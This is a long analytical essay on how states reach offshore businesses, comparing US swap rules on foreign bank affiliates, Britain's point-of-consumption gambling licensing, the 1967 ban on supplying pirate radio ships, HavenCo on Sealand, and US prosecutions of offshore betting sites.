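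In dissent, Berkovitz argued that the change invited banks to book more swaps abroad while keeping the risk at home. Data from the central databases showed that this was already common. Over a recent year, several American banks had booked more than 10% of their swaps with other banks through foreign subsidiaries, some of them close to 50%. Berkovitz also objected to relying on bank supervisors, because their supervision had failed to prevent the 2008 crisis and Congress had responded by requiring separate regulation of the swaps market.

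### The banks' case

Bank executives told Levinson that they removed the guarantees because European trading venues were turning American banks away to stay outside the CFTC's jurisdiction, and because foreign clients were threatening to take their business to other banks. Their explanation is plausible, and Benos and colleagues' data don't rule it out, because American banks would have moved the same trades to their London desks if European dealers refused to deal with American desks.

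The industry's main lobbying group, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, also argued that removing guarantees was good for the United States. In a private memo quoted by Levinson, it said regulators should encourage the practice because it reduced "the perceived transmission of risk" to the American financial system. A parent that has given no guarantee can let its affiliate fail, but Greenberger argues that it would be afraid to, because other customers would immediately doubt the rest of the group.

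Prices offer some support for Greenberger. One hedge fund's lawyer told Levinson that a client who lost a guarantee should be compensated for the extra risk, but investors said the prices they paid hardly changed. They may have expected the parent to pay anyway, or they may have had little bargaining power or enough collateral not to worry.

Banks and the CFTC's 2020 majority also argued that other regulators already covered these affiliates. That was partly true from the start, because the Federal Reserve supervised the whole group and European rules on clearing and reporting were coming into force in 2013. But Europe did not adopt comparable rules on trading venues until January 2018. The argument grew stronger as other countries adopted similar rules. Gandré and colleagues found that swaps shifted slightly back to the United States between 2015 and 2019.

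### Choosing between a guarantee and ownership

A guarantee has advantages as a basis for jurisdiction, because both parties can check it by reading the contract and it identifies a parent that must pay. But a bank can delete the guarantee and keep the affiliate, its staff and its profits. Anyone who looks at the trading data without the contracts would just seem to see European banks doing more business.

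Such a precise test also makes evasion hard to prove. Greenberger calls the removal of guarantees self-evident evasion, which the law allowed the CFTC to prevent. The banks could answer that the CFTC itself had said affiliates without guarantees faced fewer rules. The 2013 guidance defined guarantees more broadly, which gave regulators more room to object but would have required them to judge each financing arrangement on its facts.

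Consolidated ownership is an economic link between a parent and its affiliate. American accounting rules generally require a parent to include in its consolidated accounts any company in which it has a controlling financial interest, whatever the company's swap contracts say about guarantees. To escape a rule based on consolidation, a bank would have to give up control of the affiliate, and probably much of the affiliate's profit too. A regulator would notice a sale or a change in the consolidated accounts more easily than a ticked box in a private contract.

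The wider test has drawbacks. It covers affiliates that a parent would allow to fail, and it puts American-owned firms in London under two sets of rules when their local competitors may face only one. A size threshold could spare small affiliates, but Berkovitz points out that the 2020 rule's thresholds apply to each subsidiary separately, so a bank approaching the limit could set up another subsidiary and put new swaps there.

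## Britain's licensing of gambling by where the customer is

Britain started from a worse position than the American swaps regulators, because by 2014 its best-known bookmakers had moved their online business abroad. Parliament brought them back under British rules without making them move that business back. It changed the basis for regulation from where the gambling equipment was to where the customer was, an approach called point-of-consumption regulation.

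### A licence that depended on a server

The Gambling Act 2005 created a single regulator, the Gambling Commission, and made it a crime to provide gambling without a licence where the Act required one. According to the Department of Culture, Media and Sport's explanatory notes, *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014* (2014), an online or telephone gambling company needed a licence only if at least one piece of its gambling equipment was in Great Britain. A casino site with all its servers in Gibraltar could therefore take bets from customers in Manchester without a licence.

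Companies that moved could still advertise in Britain. The 2005 Act banned adverts for most foreign gambling but exempted online firms regulated in the European Economic Area, and it treated Gibraltar as part of that area. Ministers could extend the exemption to other places by adding them to a "White List". By 2014 the list contained the Isle of Man, Alderney, Tasmania, and Antigua and Barbuda.

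Tax gave gambling companies a reason to leave Britain. In 1999 the bookmaker Victor Chandler moved to Gibraltar to escape Britain's duty on stakes. The government replaced that duty in 2001 with a 15% tax on bookmakers' gross profits, which brought some business back, but in 2009 William Hill and Ladbrokes moved their online sports betting to Gibraltar. Gibraltar's gaming tax was 1%, capped at £425,000 a year, and Britain could not have matched that without giving up nearly all of the revenue.

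### The 2014 change

Ministers introduced a bill in May 2013, and it became law a year later. Since November 2014, an operator has needed a Commission licence if people use its gambling facilities in Great Britain and it knows, or should know, that they are doing so or are likely to. This applies even if all its equipment is abroad.

The words "should know" make it hard for an operator to plead ignorance. A Gibraltar site that takes bets in pounds and advertises during English football matches can't plausibly claim it expected no British customers. An operator that doesn't want a licence has to take steps to keep British customers out.

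The Act also abolished the White List and the exemption for European firms. Advertising a gambling site that people could use in Great Britain is now an offence if the site lacks a required licence. Broadcasters based elsewhere in Europe lost their exemption too. Northern Ireland has its own gambling law, so the Act created a separate advertising offence there, with a maximum sentence of six months in prison.

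Parliament dealt with tax separately in the Finance Act 2014, which tied gambling duties to where the customer usually lives, starting December 1, 2014. According to the department's notes, the government did not intend to extend gambling duty through the licensing act, which repealed a provision that would have charged the duty to every holder of a remote licence.

Suppose British players stake £2 billion a year at a Gibraltar casino site and win back £1.9 billion. The £100 million difference is the site's gross gambling yield, the usual measure of a gambling company's income. If the site had no equipment in the United Kingdom, it owed Britain no gambling duty on this yield in November 2014. From December it owed 15%, or £15 million a year.

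### Why the large operators applied

The large bookmakers applied for licences, although many could have kept their servers and much of their staff out of Britain's reach. One obvious reason was that unlicensed firms could no longer lawfully advertise there. Betting sites are much alike, so companies spend heavily to make people remember their names. The advertising ban still had gaps more than ten years later. Focus Gaming News' *BGC AGM focuses on black market gambling threat to UK market* reports that the government planned to consult on stopping unlicensed firms from sponsoring sports teams, including Premier League clubs.

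British banks also have good reason to avoid handling money for a business that commits a crime whenever it takes a bet. William Hill and Ladbrokes ran thousands of British betting shops under licences from the same Commission. Breaking the law online would have put those licences at risk, and because both companies were listed on the London Stock Exchange, their directors would have had to explain this to shareholders. A criminal record in Britain would also have been a problem for any company seeking a licence in another country.

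It's hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered, because they all favoured the same decision. They were much weaker for a small casino site with no shops, shareholders or well-known brand.

### Gibraltar's challenge in court

The Gibraltar Betting and Gaming Association, which represented operators there, asked the High Court in London to strike down the licensing act. It argued that the act unjustifiably restricted the freedom to provide services under European Union law, and that Britain could have relied on Gibraltar's regulator. The government postponed the new rules from October 1 to November 1. Mr Justice Green rejected the challenge in October 2014.

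The association then challenged the tax, and the High Court referred questions about it to the EU's Court of Justice. In June 2017 that court held that Britain and Gibraltar counted as parts of a single member state for the purposes of the freedom to provide services. A Gibraltar company serving British customers wasn't providing a service across an EU border, so the freedom the association relied on did not apply.

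The litigation delayed the licensing rules by only a month and did not stop Britain from collecting the tax. But the ruling depended on Gibraltar's unusual status within the EU, so it gives little indication of how a similar challenge from Malta would have ended.

### What Britain reached, and when

Britain got the large firms to comply and pay without arresting anyone. Many kept staff and servers in Gibraltar, but being there no longer made much difference to licensing or gambling duty. The change was not meant to reduce the total amount of gambling.

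The growth of the licensed market since November 2014 is a poor measure of the law's success. Before then, the Gambling Commission did not license companies with no equipment in Britain, so bringing them in would have enlarged the licensed market even if nobody had placed an extra bet. In the year to March 2024, licensed online gambling had a yield of £6.9 billion, according to the Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025).

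The horserace betting levy, which bookmakers pay to support British racing, gives a cleaner comparison. Bookmakers based outside Great Britain did not have to pay it until April 2017, when ministers used a power in the 2014 Act to extend it to them. The levy raised about £50 million in the year before the change and about £95 million in the year after.

The new licensing rule came a little over seven years after the 2005 Act's rules on online gambling took effect in September 2007, and about 15 years after Chandler's departure. For most of that time, though, Britain wasn't trying to regulate these companies and had chosen to let them advertise. Once ministers introduced the bill, the change took about 18 months.

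### Estimates of the illegal market

Some operators never applied for a licence and still take British bets. Estimates of their share vary widely, and most come from people with a stake in the answer.

The lowest figure comes from Frontier Economics' *Uncovering the scale of black market gambling in Great Britain*, which surveyed more than 6,000 people and combined their answers with data from operators' customer lists. The Betting and Gaming Council (BGC), the industry's trade body, paid for the study. The highest figure comes from a 2025 report by Yield Sec, a firm that monitors gambling websites, for the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which wants tighter regulation. Journal of Cyber Policy's *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue for Illegal Gambling* reproduces the press release.

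H2 Gambling Capital, a consultancy that sells data to the gambling industry, produced the figures in The Straight's *Report says UK illegal gambling market has surged since 2019*. Regulus Partners, another consultancy, responds to Yield Sec with its own estimate in Racing Post's *Illegal bookmakers now control nine per cent of UK market*.

| Estimate by | Illegal share of the online market | Amount | Earlier figure |
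|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | 2.1% of stakes | £2.7 billion staked a year | – |
| Regulus Partners | 5.3% | – | 2.1% in 2018 |
| H2 Gambling Capital | 8% in 2025 | £16.6 billion staked in 2025 | 3% and about £5 billion in 2019 |
| Yield Sec | 9% in early 2025 | £379 million of yield in six months | £583 million in all of 2024 |

Stakes are far larger than yield because winning players often bet the same money again. Even so, the two figures for stakes differ by a factor of six. If both percentages refer to stakes, Frontier's figures imply a total market of about £129 billion and H2's imply about £208 billion, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same market. Timing may explain some of the gap, since H2 puts the steepest growth in the last two years of its period.

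The numbers don't clearly match their sponsors' interests. The BGC argues that higher taxes and tighter rules drive customers to illegal sites, so a large black market would help its case, yet the study it paid for gives the lowest share. The campaign group has more at stake in who uses illegal sites than in their market share. It says in its press release that most of the activity comes from people who have signed up to GamStop, the national scheme that bars them from every licensed gambling site, and it rejects the idea of a "black-market menace" to ordinary customers.

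### Why the Commission gives no figure

In November 2025 the Gambling Commission examined three ways to estimate how much money illegal sites take and concluded that none was ready to use. Surveys are cheap, but people remember their gambling spending badly, and many don't know whether a site is licensed. The Commission decided not to develop the survey method.

A second approach multiplies the time people spend on illegal sites by what they typically lose per minute. The Commission has loss rates from licensed sites in 2018–19, ranging from £0.07 a minute for bingo to £1.12 for casino games, but none for sports betting. Its evidence on what people play at illegal sites comes from 117 respondents. The loss rates are also out of date, as the rate for slots had fallen from £0.32 to £0.24 a minute by March 2025.

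SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* puts the time spent on illegal sites at more than 200 million minutes in peak months. If people lost money at the bingo rate for 200 million minutes, the sites would take £14 million, compared with £224 million at the casino rate.

The remaining method compares web traffic to legal and illegal sites and applies the ratio to the known yield of the legal ones. It needs fewer assumptions, but an error of only half a percentage point on a £6.9 billion market comes to £34.5 million. It also assumes that people spend at the same rate on both kinds of site, and the Commission has no good evidence for this.

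It has more confidence in trends. An earlier Gambling Commission report found that people in Great Britain visited about 1,000 illegal sites and that their use of them had not increased overall. *Illegal gambling* (Livesley, 2026) extended the series to 21 months, ending in February 2026, and again found no sustained growth.

Horse racing's international federation, the IFHA, reports a very different trend, with visits to illegal betting sites in Britain up 19-fold since 2021 (Evans, 2026, *Illegal betting website traffic surges 19-fold in Britain since 2021 says IFHA*). Both findings could be true, because the IFHA counts visits to illegal betting sites from 2021, while the Commission measures time spent on illegal gambling sites of all kinds from 2024. Most of the growth may have come before the Commission began measuring.

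In November 2026 the Commission published its first survey baseline for how many people use illegal sites. Halvorsen (2026), in *UKGC*, reports that 1% of adults and 4% of online gamblers had used one in the past year. Frontier had found that one gambler in 12 used them. These figures don't measure how much money the sites take, because a few heavy gamblers can account for much of it.

The estimates put leakage at between 2% and 9% of the online market, so licensed companies have at least 91% of the business. The trend is less clear. Regulus Partners, H2 and the IFHA, whose figures all go back to 2021 or earlier, each report an increase, and the Commission's flat series is too short to contradict them.

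### VPNs and higher duties

A virtual private network (VPN) makes a British customer appear to be somewhere else, which helps the customer get around a block and hides the visit from people counting traffic. When age checks under the Online Safety Act began in July 2025, VPN use in Britain jumped, then settled at about 40% above its earlier level, according to Ofcom data that Livesley cites. The Commission had already added 30% to its traffic estimates to account for hidden visits, and now has to guess how much more to add. The data cover all VPN use, and many people wanted only to avoid the age checks, although the SBC News headline connects the jump to illegal gambling.

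Licensed operators also face new pressure from tax. In November 2025 the government announced higher duties on online gambling, which it expected to raise £1 billion a year, according to The Christian Institute's *Millions in Britain still at risk from gambling*. The duty on online casino games rose from 21% to 40% in 2026. The Gibraltar casino with a yield of £100 million would now owe £40 million a year instead of £21 million. An illegal competitor pays none of this and can spend the money it saves on bonuses.

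The BGC warned in August 2026 that unlicensed bookmakers could take £1 billion in Premier League bets a season. Tupikova (2026) calls that figure arguable in *The BGC Puts £1bn on the Black Market*. The industry gave a similar warning in October, when the Budget raised the duty on gaming machines to 25% (Goldsmith, 2026, *UK industry warns of illegal market surge following 5% rise in MGD*).

It is too early to test these warnings. Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* that the licensed online casino market grew by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025–26, while online betting shrank by 6.6%. But that financial year ended before the 40% rate could have much effect. The argument is reasonable, because a licence is worth having only while the profit from lawful business exceeds the cost of the tax and the rules. A government that keeps raising that cost will eventually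 lose some operators or their customers.

Besides price, Leyland, of Regulus Partners, blames the £5 limit on online slot stakes and checks on whether customers can afford their losses for pushing customers away. Commission research described in Gambling.com's *Gambling Commission* (2026) suggests that people also leave because they are wary of data checks or are looking for sites outside GamStop.

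### Chasing the sites that never applied

The Gambling Commission deals with unlicensed sites by sending warning letters and asking web hosts, domain registrars and search engines to act. The Commission says a site can lose its hosting or its address for 90 days or more, and that staff later check whether it has come back. According to Halvorsen, the Commission reported 7.8 million web addresses to search engines in the six months to September 2026, compared with 397,527 in the whole previous financial year. Search engines removed about 39% of them, down from 67% the year before, though some requests may still have been pending.

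These numbers measure effort rather than results, because a single illegal casino can have thousands of web addresses, and removing one from a search page doesn't close the site. The Commission has also begun to target illegal operators' funds. *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026) reports that the Commission referred more than £40 million in suspected criminal funds for freezing between January and November. The Commission will receive an extra £26 million over three years for this work, which an executive at the bookmaker Entain called "a drop in the ocean".

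### When there is no lawful market to offer

The returning operators accepted British tax and supervision in exchange for the right to advertise and take bets openly in a large, rich market. The threat of prosecution helped, but it worked on companies that already had a lawful and profitable alternative. The United States spent years prosecuting offshore betting firms without offering most of them a licence, so most had no such alternative there.

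Britain's system contains a small ban, which gives some idea of what happens without the bargain. No licensed site may accept a customer who has signed up to GamStop. Illegal sites advertise that they are "not on GamStop", and of the search terms the Gambling Commission tracked in August 2025, the two most common were for casinos outside the scheme. This suggests that leakage is worst where customers have no legal supplier.

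The evidence for that is disputed. Leyland argues that "not on GamStop" adverts are aimed at all players. The Commission also found 3,426 payments to illegal operators in bank data that people had agreed to share (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling*). *UKGC Study* (2026) reports that 91% of those who repeatedly paid illegal sites also used licensed operators. That is hard to reconcile with Yield Sec's claim that excluded players account for most of the activity, unless many of them gambled legally before joining GamStop or used betting shops, which the scheme doesn't cover.

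A government that bans an activity outright can still copy the coercive parts of the British system, such as the advertising offence and pressure on payment companies. But it can't offer a firm a licence for the banned activity as a reward for coming forward. It has to rely on the firm's other interests in the country, as Britain could with bookmakers that also owned betting shops. A firm that sells only the banned product has little to lose by staying away.

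Point-of-consumption rules also work only on companies that want customers in the country. Britain could reach gambling companies in Gibraltar because they wanted to sell to people in Britain. If the harmful part of an activity happens before there is anything to sell, or needs no customers at all, this kind of licensing comes too late to prevent the harm.

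## Cutting off supplies and advertising to offshore radio ships

When pop stations began broadcasting to Britain from ships in 1964, the government had no power to board the ships and could not license the stations, because the BBC had a legal monopoly on radio. Instead, in 1967 Parliament made it a crime for people in Britain to supply the stations, work for them or advertise on them. Punishing those who help with an activity, as well as those who carry it out, is often called secondary liability.

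### Why the ships were out of reach

British law banned unlicensed broadcasting, but British waters then ended three miles from the coast. Beyond that, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of the country where it is registered, so a foreign ship anchored four miles off Essex could broadcast to London without breaking British law. International radio regulations prohibited broadcasting from ships outside national territory, but Britain couldn't enforce them against another country's ship.

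The Irish entrepreneur Ronan O'Rahilly launched Radio Caroline in March 1964. The National Archives cites a Gallup poll in which about a third of adults within range had listened to the station in its first three weeks. Radio London followed in December. *The 1960s pirates* (Chapman, 1990) describes how Radio London's backers spread the business across several countries. A company in Panama owned the ship, a trust in the Bahamas held the investors' interests, and advertising fees passed through Switzerland. But the British company that sold the adverts needed an office in London.

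Some stations used abandoned wartime forts in the Thames Estuary, where the older law could still apply. Roy Bates, a former army major, ran Radio Essex from a fort called Knock John, and in November 1966 magistrates fined him £100 because the fort was inside British waters (Grimmelmann, 2012, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*). In another case, judges measured the three-mile limit from a sandbank exposed only at low tide, which put a second fort within it. A ship could avoid this problem by anchoring further out.

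Ministers said the stations blocked maritime radio. Tony Benn, the minister responsible, told Parliament that a lightship had been unable to send an urgent report for about 30 minutes in February 1965, partly because of a pirate station. The disc jockey Johnnie Walker later dismissed such claims as spin. In June 1966 a rival shot dead the owner of one of the fort stations, and the government introduced its bill the next month.

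### What the 1967 Act banned

The *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* took effect at midnight on August 14, 1967. Its main offences were:

| Sections | Conduct | Who could commit the offence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Broadcasting from ships or forts in British waters, or from British-registered ships anywhere | Anyone operating the equipment, and a ship's owner and captain |
| 3 | Operating a transmitter on a foreign ship, or on a fort, on the high seas | British nationals |
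| 4 | Supplying a ship, transmitter, fuel or food; doing repairs; carrying goods or people; hiring crew | Anyone in Britain or its waters, and British nationals on the high seas |
| 5 | Supplying records or scripts, presenting programmes, advertising, publishing programme times | The same people as under section 4 |

Anyone who arranged for someone else to make a banned broadcast also committed an offence. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. Company directors could be personally liable if they had agreed to the offence or allowed it through neglect. Most suppliers were guilty only if they knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, what the ship was for. Section 7 protected people who went out to rescue a crew or treat the sick.

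The Act used several connecting factors, including a person's nationality and where they acted. On a Panamanian ship, it applied to a British disc jockey but not to a Canadian working in the same studio. A boatman carrying diesel to the ship from Harwich broke the law whatever his nationality, but a Dutch company could legally deliver diesel loaded in the Netherlands.

Parliament took a broader approach to advertising. Under section 5, advertising counted as taking place both where the station made the broadcast and wherever people received it. An American company that bought airtime from New York was therefore advertising in Britain, much as a Gibraltar casino now needs a British licence if it has customers in Britain. Britain had little hope of punishing a company with no British business, but such a company also had little reason to advertise to British listeners.

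### A treaty about suppliers

The Act implemented the Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts transmitted from Stations outside National Territories* (1965). Each member had to punish its own nationals, and foreigners acting on its territory, for running such stations or knowingly helping them. The help it listed included equipment, supplies, transport, programmes and advertising services. The Nordic countries and Belgium had already passed laws against supporting offshore stations in 1962, according to Hansard (1964), the official record of Parliament.

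When Britain signed the agreement, it said it meant to stop bulk supplies such as diesel and did not want to prosecute someone for selling a packet of cigarettes to a sailor on shore, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The Act's wording was stricter and covered any goods supplied for the "sustentation or comfort" of people on board.

One of Caroline's two ships was anchored off the Isle of Man, which makes most of its own laws. The island's parliament, Tynwald, opposed the ban, so the British government imposed it through an Order in Council, a decree made in the Queen's name. The order took effect at midnight on August 31, 1967, and closed the nearest friendly port to the ship.

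### What happened to each station

The fan history *No Man Will Ever Forget Monday August 14th Nineteen Hundred and Sixty-Seven* follows the ten stations that were on the air at the peak in 1966:

| Station | Base | Went off the air | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Essex (by then called BBMS) | Fort | December 25, 1966 | Conviction for broadcasting inside British waters |
| Radio City | Fort | February 8, 1967 | The same |
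| Radio 227 | Ship | July 23, 1967 | Closed without warning |
| Radio 390 | Fort | July 28, 1967 | Lost its last court case |
| Radio 355 | Ship | August 6, 1967 | Service contract not worth renewing before the ban |
| Radio London | Ship | August 14, 1967 | Too few advertisers |
| Radio Scotland | Ship | August 14, 1967 | The ban |
| Radio 270 | Ship | August 14, 1967 | The ban |
| Caroline North and Caroline South | Two ships | March 2–3, 1968 | Unpaid Dutch creditor took the ships |

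Radio London closed nine hours before the ban began, although it had always insisted that it would carry on. Its sales company couldn't find enough international advertisers to support the station, or British ones prepared to break the law.

Caroline opened an office in Amsterdam and brought in its crews and supplies from the Netherlands. Most of its British presenters left, though Walker and Robbie Dale stayed on the southern ship. O'Rahilly planned to fund the station through international advertising. Instead, according to *Radio Caroline* on the fan site stellamaris.no, it relied on record companies and pop groups, which paid £100 a week for 30 plays of a record. Each ship cost about £1,000 a week to run, so Caroline needed about 20 such deals at a time to keep both at sea.

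The station also had trouble getting money out of Britain, and the devaluation of the pound in November 1967 made its Dutch bills harder to pay. By March 1968 it owed £70,000 to Wijsmuller, the Dutch tug company that crewed and supplied its ships. *Part Nine* of another fan history describes how Wijsmuller's men boarded both ships, cut their anchor chains and towed them to the Netherlands.

Eight of the ten stations were off the air about three years and five months after Caroline's first broadcast, either because Britain had silenced them or because they had otherwise closed. A private creditor silenced Caroline itself after almost four years.

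### The gap in the Netherlands

The Netherlands signed the European agreement in July 1965 but did not ratify it until August 1974. Until then, Dutch firms could do much of what the 1967 Act prevented British firms from doing. The ships off the Dutch coast included those of Radio Veronica and Radio Northsea International.

Britain jammed Northsea's signal without touching its ship. The minister, John Stonehouse, said in Hansard (1970) that he had switched on a British transmitter on the same wavelength because Italy and Norway had complained of serious interference. Jamming also makes the wavelength useless to everyone else in the area.

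Caroline also came back. The creditors' ships went to auction in May 1972, where a scrap dealer bought the smaller one, the *Mi Amigo*, for about £2,400 and later resold it. O'Rahilly returned it to sea near the Veronica and Northsea ships. Its unpaid former captain and crew then had it chained to a Dutch quay until O'Rahilly found $10,000 for their wages, according to Time's *Bittersweet Caroline*. The ship was broadcasting again in January 1973.

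A Dutch law similar to Britain's took effect in 1974, and Veronica and Northsea closed, but Caroline still didn't stop. According to Robertson's *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, it stayed on the air intermittently until the *Mi Amigo* sank in a storm, and it later returned on another ship. Spain did not ratify the agreement until 1988, so a station that lost its Dutch suppliers in 1974 could still look for others elsewhere in Europe.

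In October 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve. The 1967 Act applied to all British waters and gave the police their normal powers there, so the change extended both the ban and those powers nine miles further out. Bates's son Michael had bought equipment for a new station on another fort, Roughs Tower, but shelved the project because of the extension. The Broadcasting Act 1990 then gave British officers powers to board ships and seize equipment, in some circumstances even on the high seas.

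### Radio 1, bad finances and the Act

The BBC launched Radio 1, its own pop station, on September 30, 1967, and hired several of the pirates' presenters. By then eight of the ten offshore stations had been off the air for at least six weeks, so competition from Radio 1 does not explain their closure. Radio 1 gave listeners, though not advertisers, a lawful substitute, which probably made the ban easier for the public to accept. It could also have drawn listeners away from Caroline that winter.

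Poor finances are a better rival explanation. Radio Essex could not pay its staff in the autumn of 1966, well before the Act, and Chapman describes Caroline's affairs as in "seemingly permanent" chaos. The £70,000 debt to Wijsmuller also looks too big to blame on the ban alone. At £2,000 a week, that sum would have run both ships for 35 weeks, but the Act had been in force for only 29. Either some of the debt predated the Act or the ships cost more to run than the fan site reports.

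But Radio London was well run, with about £1.5 million in backing and estimated advertising sales of more than £1 million in 1966. It closed because the Act took away its advertisers. Before the Act, Caroline's southern ship also earned far more than it cost to run, by one estimate £15,000 a week in 1965. Most likely, the older law closed the forts, the new Act closed most of the ships, and Caroline's bad management determined how long it could survive without normal advertising.

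Radio London, the better-run station, gave up first. Chapman argues that its owners wanted legal commercial radio in Britain and had courted the establishment from the start, so a criminal conviction would have damaged their plans. O'Rahilly had less to lose. Cutting off support works best on businesses that depend on respectable partners. American officials later tried to block payments to offshore betting sites for the same reason.

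### HavenCo and the fort that became Sealand

After losing the case over Knock John, Bates moved to Roughs Tower, about seven miles off the coast. The government offered Bates £5,000 to leave, and Bates asked for £90,000. In September 1967 Bates declared the fort an independent country, the Principality of Sealand. An English court ruled the next year that it couldn't try Bates and Michael on firearms charges because the fort was outside British waters. Officials then decided that Bates was doing no real harm and left the family alone. The 1987 extension put Sealand inside British waters, but the government never evicted the family.

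In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs started HavenCo, which rented out server space at the fort. The founders promised customers a "data haven" where they could store material that was illegal elsewhere and where no foreign court could order its release, but they banned child pornography, spam, hacking and the laundering of drug money. Their business plan forecast that annual revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

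HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest service cost $750 a month, and co-founder Ryan Lackey estimated that its prices were ten times those of comparable companies on land. The cable to England was late, and the company providing service through it later went bankrupt, which cut Sealand off for two months. The backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time, and everything else had to come out by boat.

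The legal protection was also much weaker than it sounded. Suppose a company in New York keeps its emails on Sealand and a judge orders it to hand them over. The judge can't seize the server, but can fine the company or jail its executives until they retrieve the emails. To be safe, a customer would have had to move its whole business out of the court's reach, and Sealand had no room for that. Gambling companies that wanted to take payments in a country usually had to incorporate there, and they then tended to rent servers there too.

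Customers who didn't care about the law had cheaper choices. Criminals could rent a server with a stolen credit card, and people who wanted free films or music used file-sharing networks.

The final dispute was between HavenCo and its hosts. In 2002 Lackey wanted to take on a business that would stream films without the studios' permission. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. That November Sealand agreed to take over HavenCo and restructure its debts, but Lackey says the family broke the agreement within days and shut him out. Michael Bates disputes this account and says he also put a lot of work into the company for almost no return. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

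The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attribute HavenCo's failure largely to governments' power over intermediaries, especially banks. Grimmelmann accepts that this contributed but argues that HavenCo also suffered from too little law, because Sealand had no independent court that could hold its ruling family to a contract. The record fits both explanations, and Britain never had to raid the fort. Lackey concluded in a 2003 talk to hackers that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc."

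## Payments, seizures and arrests against offshore betting sites

From the mid-1990s, betting sites in places like Antigua, Costa Rica and the Isle of Man took billions of dollars from American gamblers. The United States treated the business as a crime, but the host states allowed it and had little reason to help close it. Antigua fought the American ban at the World Trade Organization. So American prosecutors had to target whatever the sites kept or needed in the United States, or in countries willing to help.

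Some operators had left the United States to escape its gambling laws. Others, such as PokerStars, were foreign from the start, so the United States was only a market for them.

### Two laws aimed at the operator

The Wire Act of 1961 makes it a crime for anyone in the betting business to knowingly use a phone line or other wire to send bets, or information that helps people place them, across state or national borders. The maximum sentence is two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Gambling* explains that prosecutors apparently can't use the act against ordinary gamblers, and that the Justice Department eventually decided it covers only sports betting.

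The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which became law on October 13, 2006, targets payments and leaves other state and federal laws to determine which gambling is illegal. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acceptance of any financial instrument for unlawful Internet gambling* bars gambling businesses from knowingly accepting card payments, bank transfers or cheques for illegal online bets. The Act also required regulators to make payment companies block such payments. There are far fewer banks than gamblers, and regulators already supervised the banks. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to have a site taken off its host's servers.

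Card payments are the easiest to stop. When a player tries to pay a casino site by card, the payment request carries a code for gambling, so the player's bank can refuse it. But if the casino has registered as a shop that sells golf balls, the code is wrong and the payment goes through. According to the Federal Register's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008), no other payment system had codes that let banks do this, so for those systems the rule relied on banks to check their business customers.

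Many banks wanted a blacklist of illegal sites. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve refused, partly because they would have had to interpret other authorities' gambling laws and partly because operators could change their payment details quickly. The two agencies gave payment companies until December 2009 to comply, more than three years after the Act, and then extended the deadline.

### Jay Cohen's return

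In 1996 Jay Cohen left a trading job in San Francisco and opened World Sports Exchange in Antigua with American partners. The company advertised across the United States and collected about $5.3 million from American customers in one fifteen-month period. FBI agents in New York opened accounts and placed bets, and prosecutors charged Cohen in March 1998. Salon (2000) reports that prosecutors charged 21 people from nine sites that spring, and that Cohen was the firm's only partner who returned to face trial.

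Cohen argued that the bets took place in Antigua, because customers wired money to accounts there and the company then placed bets from those accounts. He also relied on an exception for betting information sent between two places where betting is legal, noting that placing a bet was not a crime in New York. In *United States of America, Appellee, v. Jay Cohen, Defendant-appellant* (2001), the Second Circuit appeals court rejected both arguments. The court held that a New Yorker who asked for a bet and received an acceptance had placed a bet, wherever the account was, and that betting was unlawful in New York even if the bettor committed no crime. It also held that Cohen's reading of the law was no defense, because he knew what the company was doing.

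The judge sentenced Cohen to 21 months in prison and fined him $5,000 (Goss 2001, *Jay Cohen's Brave New World*). His partners stayed in Antigua and kept taking bets, and Today's *Americans stranded in paradise* later described their business as booming. Prosecutors had also charged the owner and an employee of another Antigua site in March 1998, and both were still fugitives eight years later, according to Ames's *Internet Gambling Operators Indicted*.

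### An arrest between flights

After his 1993 arrest in New York, the bookmaker Gary Kaplan moved to Florida and then to Costa Rica. His business became BetOnSports, whose parent company sold shares to the public. The Department of Justice's *Eleven Individuals and Four Corporations Indicted on Racketeering, Conspiracy and Fraud Charges* (2006) alleges that Kaplan failed to pay tax on more than $3.3 billion in American bets.

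The chief executive, David Carruthers, was British. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and running a betting company was legal in Britain. But The Register's *Gambling boss gets three years* (2010) reports that officers arrested Carruthers in Dallas in July 2006, while he was changing planes on the way to Costa Rica. An arrest in transit needs no help from another government, but it depends on the suspect making the mistake of travelling through the country that wants to arrest him. The court had kept the indictment sealed for more than six weeks, so Carruthers had no public warning.

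The day the charges became public, a judge ordered the company to stop taking American bets, and the FBI began telling four phone companies to cut off its lines. The company fired Carruthers and failed to appear in court, according to *Significant Cases*, a chronology of the prosecution. It still closed its American operations in August, according to *BetonSports Still Stiffing U.S. Bettors* (Mark, 2006). It pleaded guilty the following May. By then Kaplan had been arrested in the Dominican Republic and was also in custody.

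Carruthers received 33 months in prison. Kaplan received 51 months and agreed to forfeit $43.65 million. The company was fined $28.2 million, but lawyers on both sides thought it would probably never pay, according to the Associated Press's *BetOnSports fined $28 million, gets probation* (2009). It still owed American gamblers $7–8 million.

### Why the listed companies left

Congress passed the payments law early on Saturday, September 30, 2006. By Monday, PartyGaming, the world's largest online gambling company, had announced it would stop taking American players. Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S* reports that the other publicly traded companies followed, and that online gambling shares in London lost $8 billion in a day.

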